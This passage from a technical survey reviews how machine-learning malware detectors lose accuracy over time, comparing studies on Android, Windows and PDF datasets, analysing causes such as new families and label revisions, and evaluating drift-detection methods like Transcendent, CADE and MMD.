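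An older Windows experiment found a much larger loss. In the survey's account, Saxe and Berlin (2015) split their files at 31 July 2014 by compile date, the creation date recorded in a Windows program. Detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 95.2% to 67.7%. Malware authors can easily alter the compile date, so some files may have been on the wrong side of the split. The experiment had only one test period, so it did not measure how quickly the loss developed.

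EMBER2024 is the most recent large test and the mildest. Joyce and colleagues collected 50,500 files a week for 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. Nearly nine in ten are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Each week's selection excludes files nearly identical to ones already chosen. The first 52 weeks are the training set, and the last 12 are the test set of 606,000 files. An untuned LightGBM model reached the 94.48% recall at a 1% false positive rate mentioned earlier.

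They also report ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. Models trained and tested on a single file format scored 0.998 or more for the three kinds of Windows program, about 0.99 for Linux programs and PDFs, and 0.987 for Android apps. The lower Android score is weak evidence about drift, since the EMBER format ignores the structure of an Android app and summarises only its raw bytes, readable text and a few general facts.

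Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features resist drift over small gaps in time. The scores are consistent with that, but a single score for all twelve weeks does not show whether detection declined over that period. The model might have caught 97% of malware in the first week and 92% in the last, or the same share throughout. Other large Windows benchmarks have the same limitation. SOREL-20M, for example, has almost 20 million files from January 2017 to April 2019, but reports a single ROC AUC of 0.998 for its LightGBM model over the whole test.

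Some detectors also fail within three months. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports that, on a collection called INTERNAL2019, models trained in July and early August 2019 caught only 60% to 75% of the malware in some October weeks, while models trained in September caught over 95%. The newer models' success rules out the explanation that October's malware was simply harder to detect. By the end of November, some of the old models were back above 80%. The EMBER2024 model held up better over a similar gap, possibly because it was trained on a full year of files, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

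### PDF documents

Kan and colleagues found almost no decay in a detector of malicious PDFs. Their data came from Hidost, a tool that represents a PDF by the paths through its internal structure, and covered 1,465,737 harmless files and 102,234 malicious ones over 14 weeks in 2012. Trained on the first four weeks, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an AUT of 0.97 for F1 over the next ten, with small dips in test weeks 3 and 5. Kan and colleagues suggest that the structure of malicious PDFs is easy to recognise, since many attacks rely on embedded JavaScript, and that ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear.

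*Detecting malicious PDF using CNN* (2020) reports the opposite result for a neural network. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the network detected 36% of 9,300 files that VirusTotal first received between 15 February and 15 March 2019. It still did well on one family, Sonbokli, which few antivirus engines recognised when its files first appeared. So PDF detectors can decay badly, and the stable result from 2012 probably reflects that detector's features and the short test as much as the file format.

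### Commercial products with their updates stopped

Testing organisations have also tested commercial antivirus products without updates. In its retrospective tests, AV-Comparatives used to stop a product's updates on a fixed date and then test it on malware that appeared afterwards. Virus Bulletin's "reactive and proactive" tests originally compared how well a product detected malware from the three weeks before the vendor submitted the product with how well it detected malware from the week after. The difference roughly measures how much detection a product loses in its first week without updates.

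These tests date from the 2000s and 2010s, and they don't measure a learned classifier on its own. The products combined signatures, hand-written rules and other methods, and a signature for one file stops being useful as soon as attackers switch to another. A sharp fall in detection after the freeze could therefore come entirely from the signatures, even if a learned component performed as well as before. Freezing also handicaps products that look files up on their makers' servers.

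### Why there is no single half-life

The main results differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| Study | Files | Training period | Test period | Malware share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, Drebin | Android | 2014 | 2015–2018 | 10% in the test | Yearly AUT for F1 from 0.72 to 0.39 |
| Haque and colleagues, LightGBM | Android | 2013–2014 | 2016–2025 | From 41% in 2016 to 0.05% in 2025 | F1 from 0.975 to 0.472 |
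| Kan and colleagues, EMBER | Windows | January–March 2017 | April 2017–December 2018 | 37% overall | AUT for F1 of 0.80 |
| Saul and colleagues, static baseline | Windows | Up to September 2019 | October 2019–September 2020 | 55% overall | F1 from 0.975 to 0.91 |
| Joyce and colleagues, LightGBM | Six formats | September 2023–September 2024 | September–December 2024 | 50% | Recall of 94.48% at 1% false positives |
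| Kan and colleagues, Hidost | PDF | Four weeks in 2012 | Ten weeks in 2012 | 7% overall | AUT for F1 of 0.97 |

A half-life does not fit any of the longer series, because performance did not fall by the same proportion in every period. Drebin kept 71% of its AUT from the first test year to the second, 76% from the second to the third, and all of it from the third to the fourth. The BODMAS model held steady for nine months and then declined quickly. Several detectors recovered without being updated.

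The rates probably differ partly because of the platform. Kan and colleagues argue that Android changes quickly and has a large and varied app market, whereas Windows has a longer development cycle and the PDF format is stable. This is plausible, but the Android and Windows studies also used different features. Many of Drebin's features are specific names and addresses that a developer can change in the next version, while much of the EMBER format consists of statistics about the whole file. None of these studies tested the same kind of features on both Android and Windows over the same years.

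Labels and sampling could produce a similar contrast. EMBER counted a Windows file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines detected it, while TESSERACT required four detections for an Android app. Malware that 40 engines recognise probably resembles malware they already knew, so a test built from it will tend to show less decay. Removing near-duplicates, as Joyce and colleagues did, has the opposite effect because it takes out easy copies that would raise the score.

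Measured decay also depends on the operating point, meaning the threshold and the false positive rate it allows. When the threshold is strict, a small drop in a malware sample's score may put it below the threshold even though the model still ranks it above nearly all goodware. Such drops would hardly change ROC AUC but could greatly reduce recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. F1 also rises with the share of malware, so a loss of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing on TESSERACT's data, with 10% malware, as on BODMAS, with 55%.

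Finally, the rate of decay depends on when training ended. Galen and Steele (2021) studied this on Windows in *The Effect of Training Set Timeframe on the Future Performance*, ordering programs by the date they were first seen and varying both the training period and the model. Chow and colleagues found a similar effect, temporal luck, on Android, where Drebin's AUT over a one-year test varied by as much as 0.15 with the choice of training year.

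## What causes the decay?

A detector that is not retrained can lose accuracy for at least five reasons. New malware families appear, and old families change. Goodware and the operating system also change. Some features may have identified only one family or period in the training data, rather than malicious behaviour in general. Antivirus companies also revise their verdicts, so the same answer from the detector can count as right one year and wrong the next. These causes overlap, since a new family usually brings new features and a revised label can make an old family look new.

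### New families

Joyce and colleagues used EMBER2024 to test the effect of new malware families directly. They found 75 families with at least ten files in the twelve test weeks and none in the training year, 2,709 files in all. They ran their LightGBM model on these files and the test set's 303,000 harmless files. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.899, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. This area is the model's average precision across all levels of recall, so a perfect model scores 1.

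The scores of 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 on the new-family test aren't fully comparable, because malware makes up half of the first test but less than 1% of the second. At the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate, the model flags about 3,030 harmless files in either test. In the full test it also catches 94.48% of the malware, about 286,000 files, so precision is 0.99. If it caught the same proportion of the 2,709 malicious files in the new-family test, it would flag about 2,560, and precision would be 0.46. The model could therefore score no more than about 0.97 even if those 2,709 files came from known families. New families are probably harder to detect, but some of the gap comes from the smaller share of malware. A fairer baseline would be a random sample of 2,709 malicious files from known families, mixed with the same harmless files.

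The 2,709 files from new families were also only 0.9% of the malicious test files over those twelve weeks, so missing all of them would have lowered recall by less than one percentage point. That share is a lower bound, because it excludes families with fewer than ten test files, and about 16% of the malware in EMBER2024 has no family label.

The effect can be much larger when the test contains only unfamiliar families. Tran and colleagues studied classifiers that represent an Android app as a network of functions calling one another. These classifiers were more than 94% accurate on a standard benchmark, but accuracy fell by up to 45% on "unseen variants" of known families. Tran and colleagues use "family" for a broad category such as adware and "variant" for a group such as Airpush, which most other researchers call a family, so the test used new families of a familiar kind. The classifiers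 sorted apps into several classes, so the drop in accuracy doesn't directly measure how much malware they would miss.

### Tracing a drop to particular families

Before comparing APIGraph and Transcendent, Chow, Kan and colleagues looked for the causes of a drop in performance in a single dataset. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), they trained a linear model on Drebin's features, using Transcendent's apps from the first six months of 2014. They split each later month's apps in half and tested the model on one half. Then they trained a second model, the oracle, on the original training data plus the other half, and tested it on the same apps as the first. Because the oracle was also trained on apps from that month, the gap between the two F1 scores estimates how much the original model loses by not being trained on them.

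They picked the three months in which this gap grew most. For each family, they then calculated the share of the month's apps that only the oracle's extra knowledge had caught:

*m* = max(0, (TP of the oracle − TP of the original model) / *N*)

Here TP is the number of that family's apps that a model correctly flags, and *N* is the number of apps in the month. To keep the work manageable, the analysis covers only the five largest of the dataset's 177 families, after a check found similar decay in this smaller dataset.

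Airpush accounted for the gap in month 25, and Airpush and Dnotua together accounted for it in months 31 and 52 (January 2017 and October 2018, counting from the first test month, July 2014). In the extended TESSERACT study, which used the same apps, Drebin scored very low in the quarters containing those last two months. The first six months of 2014 contained no Dnotua apps. When Chow and colleagues added some from months 31 to 36 to the training data, performance improved greatly, although some drops remained. Nobody could have trained on those later apps in advance, but the improvement is good evidence that one family caused much of the loss.

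The Dnotua family was new to the training set but perhaps not to Android. In LAMDA, which draws on the same archive, Haque and colleagues found Dnotua in every year they covered from 2013 to 2024. A larger or more varied training set might have included it. A breakdown by family is also incomplete, because more than 150,000 of LAMDA's roughly 370,000 malicious apps have no family label.

### Changes within old families

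Chow and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the five families, on goodware and that family's apps from roughly the first six months in which it appeared. They then measured recall on later apps:

| Family used for training | Later apps of the same family caught | Later Dnotua apps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% | 0% |
| Dnotua | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Dowgin | 84.0% | 1.1% |
| Airpush | 51.4% | 0.2% |
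| Kuguo | 36.8% | 1.2% |

Revmob and Dnotua changed little in ways that affected detection, while Airpush and Kuguo changed a lot. The last column shows that training on the other families did little to help a model detect Dnotua. The model trained on Dowgin detected 93.7% of later Kuguo apps, far more than the model trained on Kuguo itself. The two families may share code, or antivirus engines may not separate them consistently.

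Some Windows families also look stable, at least beneath their outer layer. Malware authors often pack a program by compressing or encrypting its code and attaching a small routine that restores it when the program runs. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) studied more than 3,500 unpacked samples from three families, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient, with creation dates from 2003 to 2009. They described each sample by its pairs of consecutive machine instructions and measured its similarity to an early sample of the same family. They expected similarity to fall over time, but it stayed level. A decision tree was also about as accurate when trained on older samples (99.78%) as when trained on newer ones (99.69%).

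Singh and colleagues caution that three families don't represent malware in general. The creation dates also weaken the result, because 1,548 of the 1,902 Agent samples carry one of three creation times, all within ten days in December 2008. For that family, the study mostly compared near copies. The goodware in the retraining test was Windows XP system libraries, which probably made the test easy.

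Haque and colleagues measured how stable the features were in LAMDA's 100 largest families. They put each family's apps in date order, split them into ten equal groups and compared neighbouring groups by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two groups share divided by the number found in either. The scores varied widely among families and over time. Only ten families appeared in every year up to 2024. In a year-by-year comparison, most of those ten were fairly steady, including Airpush, but Dnotua, Umpay and FakeApp fluctuated sharply, especially around 2017 and 2018.

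Chow and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Airpush and Dnotua. The two measures can conflict because Jaccard similarity counts every feature equally, whereas a trained model depends heavily on a few. A family can therefore keep most of its features but lose the few the model used to detect it, or change most of its features but keep those few.

### A measure of which features fade

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, combine a feature's importance and its trend in a single number. Their model is Drebin's, with a constant *b* added to the score so that an app counts as malware when its score is at least 0. Let *p*ⱼ(t) be the share of month *t*'s malware that contains feature *j*. The average score of that month's malware is then:

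average score(t) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ(t), over all features *j*

The weights *w*ⱼ of a frozen detector don't change, so the average can move only if the shares do. Angioni and colleagues fit a straight line through each feature's monthly shares and call its slope *m*ⱼ. The feature's temporal stability is the product:

δⱼ = *w*ⱼ × *m*ⱼ

The sum of all the δⱼ approximates the monthly change in the average malware score. A large negative value means that the feature is pulling malware towards the harmless side of the boundary. Two of the features they list show how this works:

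| Feature | Weight *w* | Monthly change in share *m* | Stability δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| App asks to be notified when another app is installed | 0.703 | −0.032 | −0.022 |
| App contains the address of a popular website | −0.437 | +0.049 | −0.021 |

The first feature, which the model treats as a sign of malware, is becoming rarer in malware by about 3 percentage points a month. The second, which the model treats as a sign of goodware, is becoming more common in malware by about 5 points a month. Together these trends lower the average malware score by about 0.044 a month, or 0.44 over ten months if both continue. Neither could continue for long, since a share that grows by 5 points a month would go from zero to 100% in 20 months.

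Angioni and colleagues applied this to the apps of the original TESSERACT study, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 and 2016. The average score of goodware hardly moved, while that of malware sank and fell below zero after ten months. Roughly 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the decline. (They then used the ranking to train a more stable classifier.)

The measure has limits as an explanation. The average score can fall without any app crossing the decision boundary, if the apps that lose points started far above it. More importantly, δⱼ cannot separate change within families from change in the mixture of families, because a feature's share can fall at the same rate whether a family stops using it or a family that always uses it becomes less common.

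### Features that stood in for something else

A model gives weight to any feature that correlated with malware in its training data, whether or not the feature is harmful. Chow and colleagues found that their oracle recognised the missed Dnotua apps by only three features. It had greatly increased the weights of two of them: the web address of a Google tracking and advertising service, and a function that starts a background task. The address appears in 89% of Dnotua apps, but also in 39% of goodware and 37% of malware overall, so it is almost useless for telling malware from goodware in general. It helped only because Dnotua was common at the time.

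Such stand-ins can remain useful for years. The strongest feature for identifying the Revmob family was a web address containing the family's name, and it was still the strongest two and a half years later. For Airpush, however, most of the top features from the first month had dropped out of the top five by month 31.

In LAMDA, most of the top features behind the predictions changed from month to month. Haque and colleagues listed each month's 100 most influential features using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The Jaccard distance between consecutive lists (one minus their similarity) was mostly close to 0.9, so neighbouring lists typically shared fewer than 20 features. Some of this turnover is surely chance, because each list came from only 100 test apps. Turnover also depends on the dataset, since it declined over the years on APIGraph.

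### Goodware and the operating system

In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues separate two kinds of change: new samples can bring features that were absent from training, or existing features can become more or less common. The distinction helps explain the effect of operating system updates. A model like Drebin has no weight for a function that did not exist when it was trained, so calling that function does not directly change an app's score. The update does harm if apps use the new function in place of an older one that the model had a weight for. In the Android experiments above, the damage came from features that were already present in training. Both features that the oracle reweighted for Dnotua had small weights in the original model.

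To isolate the effect of goodware, Chow and colleagues trained another oracle on only the malware from each test month. It did about as well as the oracle trained on both classes, so including the month's goodware added little. This agrees with the steady goodware scores that Angioni and colleagues measured.

But in the extended TESSERACT study, Drebin's false positive rate roughly doubled on the same apps. Both findings can be true, because a change of that size barely affects F1. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious and the detector catches 30, doubling the false positive rate from 1% to 2% lowers F1 only from 0.43 to 0.41.

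### Labels that change later

Revising labels can change a model's measured score even when the files and the model stay the same. In EMBER2024, no engine flagged 6,315 files at first, but rescanning later identified them as malware. When Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the same 303,000 harmless ones, their model's precision-recall area was only 0.572, compared with 0.899 for new families, even though malware made up more than twice as large a share of the test. With labels from the first day, all 6,315 files would have counted as goodware, and each one the model let through would have counted as a correct answer instead of an error.

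Label revisions can also remove apps from the malware class. In LAMDA, 44,979 malicious apps (12% of all malicious apps) had exactly four detections, the minimum for that label. Any of them would drop out of the class if one engine withdrew its verdict.

Advertising software is especially prone to label changes. Three of the five Android families in the 2023 analysis, Airpush, Kuguo and Dowgin, fall into advertising categories under the labels that Tran and colleagues used. Some of the apparent evolution in these families could therefore be a change in the labels. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate labels. Measuring the effect would require training the same detector twice, once on the labels available at the time and once on the revised ones.

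### Is drift the work of adversaries?

Researchers often attribute drift to malware authors trying to avoid detection. Angioni and colleagues sort their unstable features into two groups and interpret both as deliberate, with malware authors adding features typical of goodware and dropping features typical of malware. But these two groups follow from the definition of δⱼ. It is a product, so it is negative only when its factors have opposite signs, which means the feature is either a malware sign that is fading from malware or a goodware sign that is spreading in it. Any list of the most harmful features would therefore look like evasion, even if no one were trying to avoid detection. Angioni and colleagues say that more evidence is needed on why these features cause decay.

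Several of the trends have ordinary explanations. Links to popular websites may be spreading in malware because they are spreading in all kinds of apps. Four of the 20 unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list have nearly identical names and appear to be versions of one software component. Three indicate malware and are becoming rarer, while the fourth indicates goodware and is becoming more common in malware. A new version of the component could simply be replacing older ones.

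Better evidence would come from observations on which the two explanations disagree:

| Observation | Expected from evasion | Expected from ordinary change |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in goodware | Goodware does not follow the same trend | Goodware changes in a similar way |
| Timing | Changes cluster soon after products start to detect a family | Changes follow new Android versions or software components |
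| Which features change | Mostly those that detectors rely on | Equally common features change whether or not detectors use them |
| Malicious code | Stays the same while its packing changes | Gains functions and fixes |

Singh and colleagues provide some evidence on the last row. They distinguish natural evolution, such as new functions and bug fixes, from environmental evolution, such as a new compiler, and from polymorphic evolution, in which automated tools disguise a program to create many different-looking copies. The hundreds of Agent samples with identical creation times probably came from one program packed many times over, which fits evasion better than routine development. Such copies differ as packed files but barely differ in their unpacked code, so the variety mainly affects detectors that analyze the packed files.

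The two Android families that changed least are evidence against deliberate evasion as the cause. Dnotua made classifiers less accurate by becoming common, while its apps changed little. For years, Revmob apps kept a web address that let a simple model detect them, so their developers were probably not trying to avoid that kind of detection.

These datasets probably understate evasion, however, because malware that fooled nearly all the antivirus engines is missing from their malware class.

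## Can drift be noticed before the true labels arrive?

The explanations above came from researchers who already had labels for the later files, but someone running a detector needs to know about failures as they happen. The most direct alarm would go off when the detector's error rate rises. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, point out that such alarms are the most common kind in drift research generally but have limited use for malware, because reliable labels arrive late.

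Before the true labels arrive, researchers look for signs of drift in the files themselves or in the model's output. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) distinguish signals for single files, which show analysts which verdicts to distrust, from signals for a whole week or month, which suggest that the model needs reassessment and perhaps retraining.

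Neither signal measures errors directly. A classifier can still label unfamiliar files correctly, and when antivirus companies revise their labels, its verdicts on files that look the same as before can become errors without raising an alarm.

### Conformal evaluation

Jordaney and colleagues introduced Transcend in 2017, and Barbero and colleagues revised it in 2022 as Transcendent. (The Android dataset called Transcendent also comes from the 2022 work.) Both systems use conformal evaluation, which compares each new file with past files of the class the model assigned to it.

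The method needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less a file resembles a given class. The classifier's own output can supply it. With a linear model like Drebin, an app just above the malware threshold would get a high nonconformity score for the malware class, and one far above it would get a low score. The developers set aside some labelled files as a calibration set, keep them out of the model's training data, and compute the same score for each. When a new file arrives, the system counts the calibration files of the predicted class that are at least as strange:

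p = (calibration files of the class with an equal or higher nonconformity score) / (all calibration files of the class)

Suppose the model labels a new app as malware and the calibration set contains 200 malicious apps. If 6 of them are at least as unlike typical malware as the new app, p is 6/200, or 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.05, the system rejects the app, meaning it withholds the verdict and passes the app to an analyst. If 60 of the 200 were at least that unlike typical malware, p would be 0.30 and the verdict would stand.

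The calibration files need labels, but the new file does not. Rejections can also be used to detect drift over a whole period. If nothing has changed, about 5% of the files in a class should have a p-value below 0.05 for that class, so a much higher share suggests drift.

A classifier's probabilities for malware and goodware must add up to 1, so a file that resembles neither class still gets a probability of at least 0.5 for one of them. Conformal evaluation calculates a separate p-value for each class, so both can be low for such a file. But this depends on the nonconformity score. If the score comes only from Drebin's output, a new malicious app that Drebin scores as clearly goodware will get a high p-value for goodware and not be flagged.

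Transcendent uses separate cut-offs for malware and goodware. Barbero and colleagues' experiments used the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration files. The cut-offs then stayed fixed, and under drift the actual rejection rate could exceed the planned one.

Setting files aside also leaves fewer for training. Transcendent's inductive version holds out one part of the data. Its cross-conformal version divides the data into several parts, holds out each in turn while training a model on the rest, and combines the models by majority vote and the median of their p-values. This uses all the data but requires training several models.

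### CADE

CADE (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned distance to measure how far a file lies from the classes in the training data. Distances between raw feature lists would be a poor guide, because most features have little to do with a file's class. CADE therefore trains a neural network to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers, so that files of the same class are close together and files of different classes are far apart.

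Each class then has a centre, and CADE measures the new file's distance *d* from it. Some classes are more spread out than others, so the system rescales the distance:

A = |*d* − median distance| / MAD

The median is taken over the class's own training files. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a training file's distance and that median. CADE uses the smallest A over all the classes and flags the file if that value exceeds a threshold. Suppose two files both get their smallest A from a class with a median distance of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.5. The file at distance 4.5 has an A of 5 and the one at distance 2.3 has an A of 0.6, so a threshold of 3 would flag only the first.

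CADE also identifies the features that make each flagged file unusual, which helps an analyst decide whether the file belongs to a new family. This information can be useful even if the model's verdict was right.

### Comparing one period with another

A few odd files do not show that the model as a whole is out of date. For that, researchers compare a recent batch of files with an earlier one. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a standard statistic for the comparison. It uses a measure of similarity between two files that equals 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge:

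k(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖² / σ)

Here ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two feature lists, and σ is a scale set from the typical distance between files. Then:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

If both batches of files come from the same population, the average similarity within each batch is about equal to the average similarity between them, and the statistic is close to 0. If the averages within the batches are 0.6 and 0.5 and the average between them is 0.4, the statistic is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. To see whether chance could produce a value that large, the test pools the files, divides them at random into two new batches many times, and recalculates the statistic each time. It raises an alarm if very few random divisions give a value at least as large as the original.

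Another technique uses a one-class support vector machine to learn a boundary around most of the files in the old batch. If 5 of 50 old files fall outside it, the ratio of outliers to inliers is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 do, the ratio is 15/35, or 0.43. The alarm goes off when the ratio changes by more than a chosen threshold. A third technique groups the files into clusters and raises an alarm when the clusters become noticeably more or less distinct.

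Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested all three on KronoDroid, a collection of Android malware. They took the 23,190 apps in its five largest families, sorted each family's apps by date, and split them into batches of 50. They then trained models to distinguish one family from another and retrained them when an alarm went off. A neural network averaged 82.5% accuracy with no retraining and 96.7% with retraining on every batch. The one-class alarm gave 94.9% while avoiding about 65% of the retraining, clustering gave 94.8% while avoiding 58%, and MMD gave 93.8% while avoiding 69%.

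These figures probably overstate what an operator could expect. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the models on the test files, which they say gives an upper bound, and chose the alarm settings from those with the best trade-offs in the same results. The alarms also monitored files already sorted by family, which an operator would not have before labels arrive. The task was to tell two malware families apart, with no goodware in the data.

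The experiment also lacks a comparison with retraining equally often at fixed intervals, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the alarms' timing. The first model learned from only 60 apps, 30 from each family, so almost any additional training might have helped.

### Comparing the rules that a model learns

Kalný and colleagues look for drift in the model instead of the files. They train a small decision tree on each period and compare what successive trees have learned. Each path through a tree amounts to a rule, such as "if the file imports this library and its entropy is above this value, it belongs to family A". For every feature *i*, they calculate:

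*s*ᵢ = Σ (conditions on feature *i* in the rule) / (all conditions in the rule), summed over the rules

A rule with three conditions, two of them on the same feature, adds 2/3 to that feature's total. Kalný and colleagues rescale the totals to add up to 1, then compare them across two consecutive periods, for example by calculating their correlation. A low correlation means the tree now relies on different features.

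They tested this on the six largest Windows families in EMBER2024, using ten features and periods of two months. Nobody knows exactly when a real family drifted, so they checked whether the signal in one period was correlated with the change in accuracy in the next. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. These are the results for trees that distinguish one family from another:

| Signal | Mean correlation with the next accuracy change | Standard deviation |
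|---|---|---|
| Change in the decision tree's features | 0.419 | 0.262 |
| The same measure with RIPPER, another rule-learning method | 0.329 | 0.445 |
| Rejection rate of inductive Transcendent | 0.230 | 0.420 |
| Rejection rate of cross-conformal Transcendent | −0.079 | 0.662 |

The tree-based signal had the highest average correlation, but it ranged from 0.09 for one family to 0.81 for another. Transcendent did better on some pairs of families, including one where it reached 0.854 against 0.361, so Kalný and colleagues suggest combining the two. EMBER2024's 64 weeks contain only about seven two-month periods, so each correlation is probably based on a handful of points and could easily be high or low by chance.

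The signals were much less reliable when the trees had to separate a family from goodware, which is closer to what a malware detector does. The best average correlation was only −0.224, with a standard deviation of 0.389, and one measure's correlation was 0.8 for the family Wacatac but −0.85 for Cosmu. There was also little decay to predict in four of the families, where accuracy stayed around 98%, though for Wacatac it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year. Shortening the periods to two weeks weakened the signals further.

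This method also needs labels for every period it examines, because each new tree is trained on labelled files. It may warn of trouble in the next period, but only once the current period's labels are available.

Neither Berruz Chungata and colleagues nor Kalný and colleagues measured how much earlier an alarm would sound than one based on errors. Alharbi and Syed have published a plan for such a test, but no results yet. They intend to use the Windows files in EMBER2024, compare each of the 12 test weeks with the same reference files from the end of the training period, and count the weeks between the start of a significant drop in performance and the alarm. They will compare alarms at the same false-alarm rate, because an alarm that went off every week would always be early. If performance decays too little during the test weeks for a useful comparison, they plan a separate analysis on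 BODMAS.

### Do uncertain verdicts contain the errors?

Rejection helps only if the verdicts a system withholds are more likely to be wrong than the ones it keeps. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro tested this in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), using Hypercube, an Android dataset from Chow and colleagues in which about one app in ten is malicious. Ten detectors, including DeepDrebin, HCC, DRMD and a version of CADE, trained on 67,953 apps from 2021 and classified 157,012 apps from the next three years. Each detector was updated monthly with labels for 400 apps, chosen because their classifications were uncertain. The study also tested two of the detectors with a second confidence score and four combinations with Transcendent, for 16 configurations in all. It reported results for the last 30 months.

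One test sorts a month's verdicts by confidence, accepts only the most confident ones, and counts the errors among them. The detectors were wrong on about 8.1% of all apps, which is not much better than labeling every app harmless. DeepDrebin's confidence was informative, since its error rate was 3.9% on the most confident quarter of its verdicts and 4.6% on the most confident half.

With CADE's distance, the error rate was 16.8% on the 1% of apps closest to a known class, about twice the overall rate. It stayed above 8.1% until the system had accepted about 35% of the apps. Many of the wrong verdicts on this dataset were on apps that looked typical, whereas CADE assumes that errors lie far from the known classes. Setting the rejection threshold more carefully won't send such errors to an analyst. Rescaling the scores into better probabilities wouldn't help either if the apps stay in the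 same order.

Herzog and colleagues also counted how many of each month's errors were among the 400 least certain verdicts, the ones an analyst would review. Random selection would have caught 11.7% of the errors on average. The 16 combinations caught between 17.2% and 30.6%, so even the best missed more than two-thirds of them.

### Why rejection can make the remaining verdicts worse

In a separate simulation, Herzog and colleagues set a rejection threshold at the start of each month, using only the scores from the previous six months. The threshold would have produced an average of 400 rejections a month over that period. These are some of the results, with F1 on all apps and on the apps that the system did not reject:

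| Detector and confidence score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Apps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, own probability | 0.385 | 0.311 | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin with cross-conformal Transcendent | 0.384 | 0.454 | 11.4% |
| HCC, own probability | 0.391 | 0.258 | 10.2% |
| HCC, fit with similar training apps | 0.391 | 0.432 | 16.2% |
| CADE, own probability | 0.383 | 0.027 | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance | 0.383 | 0.425 | 12.7% |
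| DRMD | 0.435 | 0.436 | 10.3% |

Rejection lowered F1 for nine of the 16 combinations. This can happen even when the rejected verdicts are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, and flags 60, of which 40 are malware. Its F1 is 0.50. If it withholds 20 correct detections and 5 false alarms, its error rate falls from 8.0% to 7.7%, but its F1 falls to 0.35. If it instead withholds 20 correctly classified harmless apps and 5 missed malicious ones, it removes the same number of errors, but its F1 rises to 0.52. The choice of confidence score therefore affects F1 by determining which class the rejections come from.

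That may explain why Transcendent did well here. All four of its combinations raised F1 by 6 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, although they didn't rank errors better overall than the detectors they were built on. Transcendent compares a file only with others of its predicted class, so its rejections are less likely to fall mainly on the small group of apps the detector flagged. Herzog and colleagues replaced Transcendent's usual search for cut-offs with their own label-free rule, so these results are more a test of its p-values than of the complete system.

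F1 on the accepted apps also doesn't measure the final result for users, because an analyst who examines a rejected app may still identify it as malware. A system that withholds many correct detections therefore doesn't necessarily lose them, but it takes up analysts' time with verdicts that were already right.

### Does the signal stay reliable?

For 13 of the 16 combinations, the confidence score became worse at separating wrong verdicts from correct ones over the 30 months. Herzog and colleagues measured this separation as the probability that a wrong verdict receives a more uncertain score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. For DeepDrebin, it fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six. For HCC, it fell from 0.62 to 0.48 when the confidence score came from comparison with training apps, but stayed at about 0.65 when the score was HCC's own predicted probability.

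F1 can rise while a detector's confidence becomes less reliable. On a dataset drawn from AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month with 50 new labels each month, while the reliability of its confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An operator watching F1 would have seen the detector improve, even as its uncertainty became useless for finding its remaining errors.

The number of rejections was also hard to control. A quota of 400 apps a month averaged 11.7% of arrivals. Thirteen combinations rejected only 8.9% to 11.4%, and most fell further short over time. This is probably partly because monthly arrivals fell from about 5,600 apps to 1,700, so a threshold set on busier months rejected too few apps in quieter ones.

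The rejection rate was least predictable with CADE's own probability, which rejected 23.6% of apps on average but accepted fewer than 20 apps in 31 of the 150 monthly runs (30 months with five random seeds each). Those runs account for most of the average, which implies that it rejected about 4% of apps in the other runs. Analysts would have had very few apps to review in most runs and far more than they could handle in the rest.

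These results depend partly on the data. On Hypercube, every detector's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, even with monthly updates, but on most of the older datasets Herzog and colleagues also tested, F1 stayed roughly level or rose. On APIGraph and Transcendent, unlike on Hypercube, the method with the best F1 usually also ranked its errors best. Hypercube labels an app as malware once it has two antivirus detections, so some of the apparent high-confidence errors there could come from doubtful labels.

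### Uncertainty under deliberate attack

In an earlier experiment, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary change with evasion in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*. They built 24 Android detectors by combining four neural networks with six ways of estimating uncertainty, including averaging ten separately trained networks and variational inference, which draws a network's weights at random from learned ranges. They measured uncertainty mainly by entropy, which is 1 when a detector gives a file a 50% chance of being malware and about 0.08 when it gives 99%.

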